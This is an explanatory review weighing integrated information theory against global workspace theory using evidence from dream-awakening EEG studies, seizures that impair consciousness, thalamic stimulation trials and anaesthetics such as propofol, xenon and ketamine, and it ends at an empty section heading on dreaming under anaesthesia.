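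Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016), in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, therefore compared brain responses within non-REM sleep. Over 29 nights, they stimulated the parietal cortex of six people with magnetic pulses, woke them with a sound and asked what had been going through their minds. Of 187 usable answers, 58% indicated some experience and 42% none. The pulses produced a larger negative wave at about 200 milliseconds, a sign of a down state, before reports of no experience than before reports of experience. They also affected the timing of alpha waves for a median of 159 milliseconds before reports of no experience, compared with 190 before reports of experience and 226 in wakefulness. They found no such differences between the two kinds of report two minutes before the awakenings, so the answers seem to reflect the last moments of sleep.

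This is promising but fairly weak evidence. Nieminen and colleagues recruited eleven people but could use data from only six. One of the six had responses unlike the others', so the researchers gave that person stronger pulses after the fourth night and analysed only that person's later nights. Only one of the four frequency bands, alpha, showed a significant result, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four bands. The researchers stimulated only the back of the cortex, so the study can't show whether the front behaves differently during dreams.

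### The posterior hot zone in dreams

The main evidence about where in the brain dreaming occurs comes from Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017), in *The neural correlates of dreaming*. They recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes, woke them with an alarm at irregular intervals, and sorted their answers into remembered dreams, white dreams and no experience. The first experiment used 233 awakenings of 32 people, and the second used 815 awakenings of seven people who had practised describing their dreams at home for two weeks. The researchers then used a model of the head to estimate which parts of the cortex had produced the EEG in the last 20 seconds before each awakening.

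Siclari and colleagues separately analyzed slow activity (1 to 4 waves per second), which reflects down states, and fast activity (roughly 20 to 50 waves per second), which usually reflects rapid firing. Slow activity was lower before reports of dreaming than before reports of no experience, and the difference was significant only at the back of the cortex. This region included much of the occipital lobe, as well as the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the brain. The results for fast activity were less clear.

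| Comparison | Slow activity | Fast activity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-REM: remembered dream against no experience | Lower at the back | Higher at the back, and in lateral frontal and temporal areas |
| Non-REM: white dream against no experience | Lower at the back | No significant difference |
| Non-REM: remembered dream against white dream | No significant difference | Higher in frontal and parietal areas |
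| REM: dream against no experience | Lower at the back | Higher in frontal and temporal areas |

The REM results are from only ten people, because sleepers rarely report no experience when woken from REM sleep.

In the trained group, fast activity in REM sleep also varied with what people dreamed about. When people dreamed of faces, they had more of this activity near an area that responds to faces in waking life. When they dreamed of speech, they had more near Wernicke's area, which is involved in understanding language. Siclari and colleagues found similar matches for places and movement. These results are statistically weaker than the main one, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 on one-tailed tests. But they make it less likely that people invented their dreams on waking, because an invented face would not explain activity in a face area several seconds earlier.

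In the third experiment, the researchers tried to predict dreams as they happened. A computer monitored electrodes over the hot zone in seven new participants during non-REM sleep. It woke them when slow activity was low and fast activity was high, which predicted a dream, or when the reverse was true, which predicted no experience. After the researchers discarded recordings with interference, 33 of 36 dream predictions were correct, as were 21 of 26 predictions of no experience, an overall accuracy of 87%.

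That is impressive for a prediction about private experience. But the computer timed the awakenings to moments when the signal was clear, so the accuracy would presumably have been lower at random moments. Siclari and colleagues also didn't collect or analyse the data blind, and Tononi was a co-author, so it matters whether other groups can find the same pattern.

### Dreams and the memory of dreams

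The neuroscientist Perrine Ruby (2020) argues in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* that Siclari and colleagues found at best the neural correlates of recalling a dream. Someone who reports no experience may have forgotten a dream, so the "no experience" recordings could include both dreamless sleep and forgotten dreams in unknown proportions. Researchers also can't tell exactly when a remembered dream took place or how long it lasted.

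Ruby supports the memory interpretation with studies of people who often recall their dreams. These people have more activity in the temporo-parietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex than people who rarely recall their dreams, both asleep and awake. The temporo-parietal junction, which lies within the hot zone, contributes to memory for events, so activity there could help people remember their dreams.

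Siclari and colleagues have a partial answer in white dreams, which people remember having but whose content they can't recall. If low slow activity at the back of the brain only helped people remember what they had dreamed, it should not have appeared before reports of white dreams, but it did. Fast activity in frontal and parietal areas distinguished remembered dreams from white dreams. This suggests that the drop in slow activity doesn't depend on recalling content, but that some of the frontal activity does.

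So the white dreams count against the idea that the hot zone stores dream content. But Ruby's objection still applies when people forget even having dreamed, because they will report no experience.

A report of "no experience" also may not mean that the person was unconscious. Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, woke 44 adults 1,024 times from stage 2, a fairly light stage of non-REM sleep. After 228 of these awakenings, participants reported no experience, and the researchers asked whether they had been completely unconscious or had felt a bare sense of being present or of time passing. On average, participants chose the second option about half the time.

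People who reported a bare sense of presence rated their sleep as the shallowest of all, while people who reported unconsciousness rated theirs as deep and were sleepiest on waking. The follow-up question may have suggested this distinction to them, but a distinction they had just made up would be unlikely to line up with their other ratings in this way.

If many sleepers who reported "no experience" actually had a minimal one, Siclari and colleagues were partly comparing experiences that had content with experiences that had almost none. The hot zone might then determine what a sleeper is conscious of rather than whether the sleeper is conscious. This would be easier to reconcile with GNWT, in which posterior areas supply the contents that the workspace broadcasts.

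### Attempts to find the pattern again

*The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020) was a stricter test, because the people analysing the EEG didn't know when the sleepers had been dreaming. The researchers split into two teams. One woke sleepers and prepared 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, half from before reports of dreams and half from before reports of no experience. The other tried to sort the recordings using the EEG and earlier published findings, including those of Siclari's group. It made five attempts and received more information before each new one.

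| Attempt | What the analysts knew about the recordings | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about who or what they came from | 29 of 54 |
| 2 | Which formed pairs, one dream and one dreamless, from the same person | 16 of 27 |
| 3 | Also which six came from each person | 16 of 27 |
| 4 | Also which of each person's recordings were of the same kind | 4 of 9 |
| 5 | Also which 27 made up each kind, but not which kind was dreaming | 0 of 1 |

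None of the attempts did significantly better than chance. In the first, the computer mostly grouped recordings by person, because brain waves differed more between people than between dreaming and dreamless sleep. In the last, the analysts only had to decide which of two groups of recordings contained the dreams, and they chose the wrong one, as a random guess would half the time.

The study also had only nine participants, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The team used far fewer electrodes than Siclari and colleagues, which made it harder to locate activity at the back of the cortex. And they included only static dreams, such as a single unchanging scene, which may differ less from dreamless sleep than long, eventful dreams do. The experiment shows that the pattern isn't easy to find with ordinary equipment, but it is only weak evidence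 that the pattern doesn't exist.

Wong and colleagues' explanation for their failure is a more serious problem for Siclari's result. People report fewer dreams in deeper non-REM sleep, and deeper sleep by definition has more slow waves. Slow activity might therefore indicate how deeply someone is sleeping and have no closer connection to experience. The Dream Catcher team had matched their dreaming and dreamless recordings for sleep stage, which could have removed the difference that other researchers found. In Siclari's third experiment, by contrast, slow activity over the hot zone was about ten times as high before predictions of no experience as before predictions of a dream. So the computer may have been waking people from deep sleep when it predicted no experience and from light sleep when it predicted a dream.

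If slow waves stop people from having experiences, then matching recordings for depth of sleep by choosing ones with similar amounts of slow waves removes the cause along with the confound. A general lightening of sleep should also reduce slow waves at the front of the brain, but Siclari and colleagues found a significant drop only at the back.

Other groups have had the most trouble reproducing the location of the effect. Wong and colleagues list three studies by other groups that also found less slow activity before non-REM dreams, but in frontal, central or temporal areas. These studies used between 12 and 28 electrodes and didn't estimate where in the cortex the signals came from, so they are poor evidence about location. A drop in slow activity without a known location would fit either theory. Ruby counts 14 studies before 2017 that used similar awakenings and finds their results inconsistent,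 although some later studies partly replicated Siclari's.

Measures of complexity haven't helped settle the matter. The two sleep studies that found no difference in EEG complexity between dreaming and dreamless periods were both by Aamodt and colleagues. In the first, *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience*, volunteers stayed awake all night and came to the laboratory at seven in the morning to sleep. Sleep is unusually deep after a night awake, which might have hidden a difference, but the second study found none within stage 2 sleep either.

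The DREAM database could help with the shortage of data. Wong, Herzog and colleagues combined 20 datasets with 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, and sorted the reports into the same three categories. In a first analysis of six of the datasets, they used recordings from only three electrodes to train classifiers to distinguish sleep before reports of dreams from sleep before reports of no experience. Given a random recording of each kind, the best classifiers identified the one that preceded a dream report about 59% of the time in non-REM sleep and 70% in REM sleep, compared with 50% for guessing.

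Both results were better than chance, so the EEG contains some information about whether people will report a dream. But 59% is far below the 87% accuracy of Siclari's predictions. This suggests that the signal is weak in ordinary recordings, although the two figures measure different things, and Siclari and colleagues used many more electrodes and chose when to wake people. One of the six datasets also came from Siclari's group, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

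Wong, Herzog and colleagues also ran the recordings through a program that estimates how likely a sleeper is to be in each stage. Non-REM sleep looked more like wakefulness before dreams than before reports of no experience, as expected if people dream more when their sleep is lighter. The database is large enough to test whether slow activity at the back of the brain still predicts dreams among recordings with the same overall amount of slow activity, and researchers could publish their analysis plan in advance. Many recordings have too few electrodes to show where the activity is, so the comparison between front and back will depend on a smaller set.

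### Do dreams need the prefrontal cortex?

Even if the posterior finding is correct, researchers disagree about what it implies. Lampros Perogamvros, one of Siclari's co-authors, concluded that a restricted posterior region, rather than a broad network of frontal and parietal areas, supports consciousness. The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold, quoted in The Scientist's *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming*, thought this went too far. He said the data show that the hot zone is involved in dreaming, but that stopping there would be like explaining a signature by the thumb and index finger and ignoring the brain.

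Stickgold has a point about the method. Siclari and colleagues mapped differences between dreaming and dreamless sleep, so a region that was equally active in both would not appear on the map, even if nobody could dream without it. But this is a weak defense of GNWT, because ignition is supposed to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. If the prefrontal cortex takes part in ignition, its activity should change when a dream begins.

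A defender of GNWT can reply that fast activity was in fact higher in frontal areas before remembered dreams, in both non-REM and REM sleep. Siclari and colleagues suggest that this activity might contribute particular contents, such as thoughts, or serve unconscious functions such as storing memories. The white dreams didn't differ from dreamless sleep in frontal fast activity, which seems to favour the memory explanation. But they didn't differ in posterior fast activity either, and with only 20 people, the comparison may have been too weak to detect a difference anywhere.

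The slow waves are a bigger problem for GNWT. Siclari and colleagues report that people can dream in non-REM sleep while frontal areas still show slow-wave activity. One reply is that ignition requires only a minority of prefrontal neurons, those that code for the current content, while inhibition silences the rest. A scalp electrode averages over a huge number of neurons and could easily miss a few active ones. On this view, low average prefrontal activity shows that dreaming does not require most of the prefrontal cortex, but perhaps a small part is enough.

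This reply works only if a patch of prefrontal cortex stays out of the slow waves around it, because ignition has to sustain itself, and neurons that fall into a down state soon after they are excited can't easily sustain activity. Such a patch is possible, since posterior areas seem to do something similar, and researchers could look for it with electrodes inside the skull. If they recorded widely from the prefrontal cortex and found only slow waves during vivid dreams, it would be hard to maintain, as GNWT does, that every experience involves prefrontal ignition.

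Proponents of GNWT could also give up the claim that the prefrontal cortex is always necessary. Mashour and colleagues allow that hubs in temporal and cingulate cortex may be equally important, and the hot zone in Siclari's study includes the posterior cingulate. A workspace without prefrontal neurons might then be enough for dreaming. This would reconcile GNWT with the evidence, but its predictions about where in the brain dreams occur would no longer differ from IIT's.

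It isn't clear that the prefrontal cortex is quiet during REM sleep. Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues describe a study that used recordings from inside the skull to measure how irregular the signal was in 38 cortical regions. The signal was almost as irregular in REM sleep as in wakefulness, and the main difference was in the primary motor areas. The participants didn't report their dreams, but the result suggests that vivid REM dreams are not a good example of experience without activity in the front of the brain.

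Siclari's trained participants also rated their REM dreams on a scale from pure thought to pure perception. More thought-like dreams came with more fast activity in frontal areas, and more perceptual dreams with more in parietal, occipital and temporal areas. If the frontal activity is part of the experience of thinking, the prefrontal cortex contributes to at least some conscious experiences. This is compatible with IIT, whose proponents say that the substrate lies primarily, and perhaps not exclusively, at the back of the cortex. But under GNWT, the prefrontal cortex must contribute to the perceptual dreams too.

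Lucid dreams offer a similar comparison. In a lucid dream, the sleeper realises that they are dreaming and may be able to control what happens. Lucid dreams occur mainly in REM sleep and are rare without training. A trained dreamer can signal that a lucid dream has begun by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand, so researchers know when it started without waking the dreamer.

Ordinary dreamers, by contrast, accept absurd events and rarely reflect on their situation. Mutz and Javadi (2017), in *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*, describe ordinary REM dreams as mostly perception and emotion, with little self-reflection or deliberate control. They describe lucid dreams as restoring some self-reflection and control. Siclari and colleagues accept that lucid dreams may involve additional frontal and parietal areas. They cite an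 experiment in which weak electrical stimulation at a fast rhythm increased people's self-awareness in REM dreams.

The natural interpretation is that frontal activity adds insight to an experience that was already there. The dream was vivid before the dreamer became lucid, so whatever changed at that moment can't be what made it conscious. This fits IIT well. But frontal areas may already have been active before the increase, and ordinary dreams can involve abilities that people associate with the prefrontal cortex. Mutz and Javadi note that some REM dreamers puzzle over impossible events, weigh up decisions and work out what other characters are thinking.

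### When brain damage ends dreaming

Brain damage can show whether a region is necessary for dreaming, at least if patients' reports are reliable, whereas recordings can show only that activity accompanies dreams. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Mark Solms described patients who had stopped reporting dreams after injuries either near the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes or deep in the frontal lobes. Ruby cites two other studies, from 1984 and 2004, that link damage toward the back of the brain with a loss of dream reports.

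According to Mutz and Javadi, damage to the forebrain can end dreaming while REM sleep continues, and some people still report dreams when brainstem damage prevents REM sleep. So dreaming depends on something in the forebrain that the usual signs of REM sleep don't reveal.

IIT would predict the posterior cases, because the damage falls within the hot zone. They fit GNWT nearly as well, since the workspace includes parietal cortex and depends on posterior areas for its contents. These patients remain conscious when awake, so whatever they have lost can't be necessary for experience in general.

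The deep frontal cases seem to fit GNWT better, because the patients stopped reporting dreams even though the back of the cortex was intact. But the damage may have removed something that starts or sustains dreams without being part of the experience itself. The frontal lobes are also important for motivation, so a patient with little initiative might dream and not report it.

It is hard to tell whether any of these patients stopped dreaming or only stopped remembering their dreams. Most people forget nearly all their dreams by morning, so asking a patient at breakfast is a poor test. Waking the patient repeatedly from REM sleep and asking immediately is a better test. If a patient with good daytime memory still reports nothing after dozens of awakenings, it becomes more likely that the patient has stopped dreaming, whereas frequent white dreams would point to a problem with recall. But a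 patient could have a memory problem that affects only dreams, and would then give the same answers as someone who does not dream.

Researchers could use high-density EEG to check whether a patient's hot zone still shows the pattern that precedes dreams in healthy people. This test would work better for patients with deep frontal damage than for those with posterior damage, because posterior damage itself changes the signal there. If the frontal patients' posterior cortex regularly showed the dreaming pattern and they still reported nothing, IIT would suggest that they were dreaming and forgetting it, while GNWT would suggest that the contents were there but never became conscious. The patients' reports would be the same in either case.

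## Why does consciousness fade in seizures when the cortex is so active?

In dreamless sleep, neurons in the cortex keep falling silent, so it isn't surprising that experience fades. Seizures are more puzzling because neurons across the cortex fire intensely and in step during a convulsive seizure, yet the person still loses consciousness. So neither intense activity nor strong synchrony is enough for consciousness. IIT and GNWT can both explain this, and their explanations are similar.

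### Types of seizure and tests of awareness

A generalised tonic-clonic seizure involves both sides of the brain. The body stiffens and then jerks, and the person usually stops responding in any meaningful way, according to *Consciousness as a useful concept in epilepsy classification*. In an absence seizure, which mostly affects children, the child stops and stares for a few seconds while the EEG shows spikes and waves repeating regularly, three or four times a second.

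Focal seizures begin in one part of the brain, often the temporal lobe. People stay fully aware during some focal seizures but stop responding during others, although they may still smack their lips or fiddle with their clothes. A focal seizure can also spread to both sides of the brain and become tonic-clonic.

Hospital staff test responsiveness by asking the patient questions or giving simple commands during the seizure. Afterwards they ask what the patient remembers. The current international classification, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), defines consciousness by both awareness and responsiveness. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* equates awareness with recall. By this definition, a person's consciousness was impaired if they had a vivid experience during a seizure and then forgot it.

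### The explanation from IIT

According to IIT, a conscious system must be unified and have a large range of possible states. A seizure reduces that range because it makes neurons fire together instead of in many different combinations.

For example, eight units that are each on half the time and switch independently have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns, which gives an entropy of 8 bits. (Entropy measures uncertainty about which pattern will occur.) If the units switch in lockstep instead, an average of four are still on, so there is just as much activity. But only two patterns remain, all on or all off, so the entropy of the whole falls to 1 bit.

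Each unit taken alone still has an entropy of 1 bit, so the separate entropies still add up to 8. They exceed the joint entropy by 7 bits:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\ldots,X_8) = 8 - 1 = 7 \text{ bits}$$

| How the units switch | Possible patterns | Joint entropy | Sum of separate entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 256 | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| In four pairs | 16 | 4 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
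| All together | 2 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 7 bits |

This example illustrates lost differentiation but doesn't calculate phi. Phi depends on how each unit would respond to every possible state of the others, which can't be determined from a record of their switching. If an outside pacemaker drove all eight units and they had no influence on one another, their phi would be zero, but it could be higher if they drove one another, even if the two recordings looked the same.

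Some evidence from patients fits the idea that seizures reduce the variety of cortical activity. *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues, 2022) analysed 36 seizures in 16 patients who had electrodes inside the skull. It measured complexity using permutation entropy, which ranks the measurements within each short run by size and checks how evenly the possible orders occur. Greater losses of complexity went with greater impairment of consciousness. But permutation entropy describes the signal at each site separately, so it doesn't show how many patterns the cortex as a whole can produce. The researchers worked within global workspace theory and didn't design the study to test IIT.

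### The explanation from GNWT

In GNWT, broadcasting depends on coordinated activity in distant brain areas. A seizure increases this coordination, so the loss of consciousness seems at first harder for GNWT to explain. Bartolomei and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, propose that conscious processing requires synchrony between a minimum and a maximum. To represent a particular content, some workspace neurons must be active while others are quiet. If all of them are locked into the same rhythm, the network can't distinguish one content from another.

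The main evidence for the maximum comes from *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures*, in which Arthuis and colleagues (2009) studied 12 patients with electrodes in the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. They measured synchrony between each pair of sites by how well the signal at one predicted the signal at the other, whether the relationship was straight-line or curved. They also rated each patient's loss of consciousness on a scale. Seizures that impaired consciousness produced more long-distance synchrony, especially involving the thalamus and parietal cortex. Greater synchrony between the thalamus and cortex was associated with greater impairment.

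*Alteration of global workspace during loss of consciousness* reports a similar relationship in ten patients whose seizures directly involved parietal cortex. These results are correlations, so synchrony may not be what impairs consciousness. A more severe seizure spreads further, and that spread could separately increase synchrony and impair consciousness.

There is also some evidence that people can lose awareness when the coupling between thalamus and cortex is too weak, as well as when it is too strong. Doctors can briefly impair awareness by electrically stimulating parts of the thalamus, and *The role of the thalamus in focal human epilepsy* describes cases in which this weakened the coupling.

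GNWT had predicted that consciousness would disappear after an abrupt change in coherence, and Bartolomei and Naccache count the seizure results as a partial confirmation. But they seem to have added the upper limit on synchrony after seeing those results, so the results aren't strong evidence for that limit. The addition also brings GNWT closer to IIT. Bartolomei and Naccache explain unconsciousness in seizures by a loss of "differentiation and complexity", which is very close to what a defender of IIT would say.

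### How a local seizure puts the cortex to sleep

A seizure confined to one temporal lobe leaves most of the cortex free of seizure activity. People can lose a temporal lobe and remain conscious, so it isn't obvious why a seizure there should stop them from responding.

The neurologist Hal Blumenfeld and his colleagues explain this loss of consciousness with the network inhibition hypothesis. On this account, a seizure in the hippocampus, a memory structure in the temporal lobe, spreads to deeper areas that suppress the brain's arousal systems. These systems stop stimulating the cortex, which then produces slow waves like those of deep sleep. Englot, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures*, found the predicted slow waves in recordings of 63 seizures from 26 patients. Frontal and parietal cortex on both sides produced more slow waves when the seizure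 impaired responsiveness than when it didn't.

More recent animal experiments have clarified parts of the mechanism. One proposed route runs from the hippocampus to the lateral septum, which inhibits the nucleus basalis, a major source of the cortex's acetylcholine. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* proposes a modified hypothesis in which seizures both inhibit arousal neurons directly and block some of the signals that normally excite them. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* reports less acetylcholine activity in the cortex of awake mice during such seizures. *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures* (2025) reports that the neurons that release acetylcholine also fire less.

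The evidence in people is less direct. *Nucleus basalis functional connectivity aberrations in temporal lobe epilepsy* (2026) finds that patients have abnormal links between the nucleus basalis and other brain areas, and that these links improve after successful surgery. This suggests that repeated seizures disturb the arousal system, but it doesn't show what happens during a seizure.

The sleep-like state can't explain every loss of consciousness in seizures. *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness during Focal Impaired Awareness* (Juan, Górska and colleagues, 2023) compared 129 focal seizures that impaired awareness with 50 that became tonic-clonic, recorded with electrodes inside the skulls of 41 patients. In the tonic-clonic seizures, consciousness faded as cortical activity increased, most consistently at the back of the brain. So the cortex can fail to support consciousness because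 it is too active or because it has lost its arousal.

The posterior increases fit integrated information theory, which was proposed by Tononi, a co-author of the study. They also fit GNWT, because the workspace includes parietal cortex. Blumenfeld's hypothesis doesn't favour either theory, because it explains how the cortex enters a sleep-like state but doesn't explain why someone in that state has no experience.

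### Absence seizures

Absence seizures allow a closer comparison, because the same child can respond during one seizure and not during another. In *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016) recorded 1,032 seizures from 39 children and adolescents as they watched letters appear on a screen. During seizures, correct responses fell from 83% to 58% when the task was to press a button for every letter, and from 84% to 36% in the harder task of pressing it only for the letter X.

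Most seizures either spared performance or nearly abolished it, so Guo and colleagues compared seizures with more than 75% correct responses to those with less than 25%. The seizures that impaired performance produced larger fMRI changes in all three brain networks examined, and stronger EEG signals at the front, middle and back of the head. They also lasted longer, 7.9 seconds on average compared with 3.8, but they were stronger from the start.

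This is evidence against the idea that absence seizures impair consciousness by disabling one special region. It isn't conclusive, because widespread changes could hide the effect of a particular area. Among the 11 patients who had both kinds of seizure, the MRI difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. A child who misses the letter X may also have lost attention rather than experience. In *The presence of consciousness in absence seizures* (2011), the philosopher Tim Bayne suggests that these seizures could help show which mental functions go with consciousness, but researchers would first need a way to measure consciousness that doesn't depend on those functions.

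The brain is also less active in these seizures than the large waves on the EEG suggest. McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, trained rats with absence epilepsy to lick a spout for sugar water when they heard a tone. The rats responded to 88% of tones between seizures and 0.4% during them. During seizures, the average firing rate of neurons fell from 4.5 to 3.5 times a second in the cortex and from 13.2 to 9.1 in the thalamus, but their firing became more rhythmic. An EEG electrode picks up the combined voltage of many neurons, so its signal can grow when they act together, even if each fires less.

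In the cortex, 37% of neurons fired less throughout the seizure, 9% fired more, and most of the others either fired more only at the start or showed no obvious change. The lockstep example is therefore too simple if taken strictly. But all four groups became more rhythmic, as we would expect from IIT and the revised GNWT.

Another experiment is harder to fit with either explanation. *The potential of laminar functional MRI in refining the understanding of epilepsy* describes recordings from the visual cortex of mice in which about 80% of neurons fired less during absence seizures, with no sign of synchrony among them. The researchers measured calcium inside the neurons, which changes more slowly than their voltage, so they may have missed synchrony within each spike and wave. If they didn't miss any, these seizures can impair behaviour without synchronising every part of the cortex.

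Chipaux, Vercueil and colleagues (2013) found in *Persistence of Cortical Sensory Processing during Absence Seizures* that signals from the senses still reach the cortex during an absence seizure, in both people and rats. Under GNWT, a stimulus could get early processing but fail to ignite the workspace. *EEG-fMRI in awake rat and whole-brain simulations show decreased brain responsiveness* fits this fairly well, because its scans of awake rats showed a weaker overall brain response to stimuli during seizures. But IIT also allows a signal to reach the cortex without being experienced, if the cortex is in the wrong state. The results would favour GNWT more clearly if they showed posterior cortex behaving as it does in waking life while the signal failed to reach the front.

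### Restoring awareness by stimulating the thalamus

If seizures impair consciousness by suppressing arousal, stimulating the arousal system should help even if the seizure continues. In *Stimulation of the thalamus for arousal restoral in temporal lobe epilepsy*, Blumenfeld, Yadav and colleagues tested this in five patients with implanted stimulators. They targeted the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus involved in arousal. They first adjusted the current during deep sleep, when stimulation reduced slow brain waves in all five patients and fully woke two.

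During seizures, every patient received stimulation to the hippocampus as treatment. The device also randomly delivered either real or sham stimulation to the thalamus, and neither patients nor researchers knew which. A smartwatch automatically tested responsiveness and memory. Of the first two patients to finish this phase, one did significantly better in the 16 seizures with real thalamic stimulation than in the 12 with sham. *Stimulation of the Thalamus for Arousal Restoral in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy (START)*, a 2025 report of the trial, found significant impairment during seizures in three of the five patients. Two of those three improved with thalamic stimulation, and one of those two performed as well as between seizures.

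That result is encouraging for Blumenfeld's hypothesis, but it comes from only two patients. Stimulation could also have helped by shortening or weakening the seizures rather than by restoring arousal directly.

*Modulation of neural complexity and consciousness in temporal lobe seizures* (Bratu, El Youssef and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of stimulating a different part of the thalamus, the medial pulvinar. The researchers triggered seizures in eight patients, first without stimulation and then, at least four hours later, with it. Across 11 pairs of seizures, awareness was better with stimulation in five, the same in five and slightly worse in one. In four of the five unchanged pairs, awareness wasn't impaired even without stimulation, so it couldn't have improved. Awareness tended to improve more when stimulation better preserved the complexity of the signal, with a correlation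 of 0.77.

The comparison wasn't randomised, however, and some pairs shared a seizure. One patient had two seizures without pulvinar stimulation, which scored 0 and 9 for impairment, the lowest and highest scores in the study. The researchers had used twice as much current to trigger the worse one. Both were compared with the same seizure with pulvinar stimulation, which scored 0, so one pair shows a large improvement and the other shows no effect.

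Even if a large, well-controlled study showed that stimulating the thalamus restores consciousness, the result would not help decide between IIT and GNWT. Stimulation can increase arousal, reduce synchrony and restore complexity, and both theories predict that someone whose cortex recovers in these ways should become conscious again.

### Which seizure would separate the theories?

The seizures described so far affect both the front and the back of the cortex, and so does a change that the main types share. *The Default Mode Network and Altered Consciousness in Epilepsy* (Danielson, Guo and Blumenfeld, 2011) reviews evidence that activity in the default mode network falls in tonic-clonic, absence and focal seizures that impair consciousness. The network includes medial frontal cortex as well as the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus, where IIT expects the neural substrate of consciousness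 to lie.

A better test would be a seizure that disabled the prefrontal cortex on both sides and left the back of the cortex working normally. If the patient still had experiences, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the prefrontal cortex is necessary for them. If the patient had none, that would count against IIT's claim about the posterior hot zone. A seizure that disabled the whole hot zone would be less useful. IIT predicts that experience would stop, but GNWT might predict the same, because the workspace would lose its parietal hubs and most of its sensory contents. The result would clearly favour one theory only if the patient remained conscious, which would count against IIT.

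People remain conscious during some frontal seizures. Chen summarises a study by Salardini and colleagues, who recorded frontal seizures from inside the skull. Activity increased mainly where the seizure had started when patients remained conscious, but it also increased in distant parts of the cortex when they lost consciousness. It increased even more in tonic-clonic seizures.

These cases don't refute GNWT, because a seizure in one patch of the frontal lobe, which might not even be prefrontal, leaves the rest of the workspace intact. If a patient keeps answering questions, that is a reason to think the prefrontal cortex is still working, since under IIT, too, it contributes to planning and reporting. The frontal seizures that impair consciousness don't refute IIT either, because they spread well beyond the frontal lobe. Some people have reportedly remained conscious during generalised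 tonic-clonic seizures, but without recordings from across the cortex, nobody can tell which areas the seizures had spared.

The most informative patients would be those who stop responding during a frontal seizure and later describe what they experienced. *Neural signatures of unresponsiveness vs unconsciousness during epileptic seizures*, by a group that includes Boly and Tononi, starts from growing evidence that people can lose responsiveness without losing consciousness. *How to Assess Ictal Consciousness?* (Johanson, Valli and Revonsuo, 2011) reviews interviews and questionnaires that researchers can use to ask about experiences as well as behaviour.

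But seizures often disrupt memory, particularly when they involve the hippocampus. In the thalamic stimulation trial, patients kept diaries of 197 seizures. They reported impaired awareness in 52% and impaired recall in 62%, so in at least a tenth of the seizures they reported a problem with recall but not with awareness. Other seizures may have erased all memory of being aware, which a diary can't reveal.

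Researchers could show an unusual picture or say an unexpected word during a frontal seizure, then ask about it afterwards. If a patient who had been unresponsive could describe the picture, they had very probably seen it. A patient who remembered nothing might have been unconscious or might have forgotten. A positive result would count against GNWT only if electrodes also showed that the seizure had disabled the prefrontal cortex on both sides when the picture appeared. No well-documented case of this kind seems to exist. Doctors place electrodes where they expect to operate, so they rarely cover both prefrontal lobes and the back of the cortex in the same patient.

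## What does anaesthesia show about the front and the back of the cortex?

Anaesthesia is easier to control than seizures, which start without warning and usually spread beyond the area a researcher wants to study. An anaesthetist can choose when a volunteer stops responding, hold the dose steady during a recording, and then let the volunteer wake up and describe any experiences.

Anaesthetics also differ in how much experience they leave. Suppose two drugs make people equally unresponsive, but people dream under only one of them. A brain change that both drugs cause can't be enough to abolish consciousness. A change caused only by the drug under which people don't dream is a better candidate, though some differences between the drugs may have nothing to do with experience.

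### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, gave each of 18 healthy volunteers one of the three drugs until they no longer responded to any stimulus. They measured the PCI before and during anaesthesia, stimulating premotor cortex in half of each group and parietal cortex in the other half. A few minutes after the volunteers recovered, the researchers asked what they had experienced.

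| Drug | People | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI under the drug (range) | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | No experience |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | No experience, except that one person had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking |
| Ketamine | 6 | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

The scores under ketamine didn't overlap with those under the other two drugs. The ketamine dreams had a storyline and were unrelated to the laboratory. Four of the six people on ketamine also hallucinated as they woke, but they could tell these distortions of the room apart from the longer dreams they'd had earlier. This makes it less likely that they made up the dreams on waking.

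Propofol and xenon lowered the PCI in different ways. Under propofol, the pulse produced a small response that died out near the coil, probably because propofol strengthens inhibition between neurons. Midazolam, a sedative that acts on the same receptors as propofol, also keeps the response local, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. Under xenon, the pulse set off a large, slow wave that spread widely but was much the same everywhere, as in deep sleep.

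According to IIT, propofol removes integration and xenon removes differentiation. GNWT can also explain both results, since it predicts that a pulse will die out or produce uniform activity when the workspace isn't working.

Ketamine is more useful for distinguishing between the theories because people given it still have experiences while cut off from their surroundings. If every experience requires the prefrontal cortex, ketamine dreams must require it too, but the perturbational complexity index (PCI) can't show whether the prefrontal cortex takes part in them.

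### How often people dream under anaesthesia

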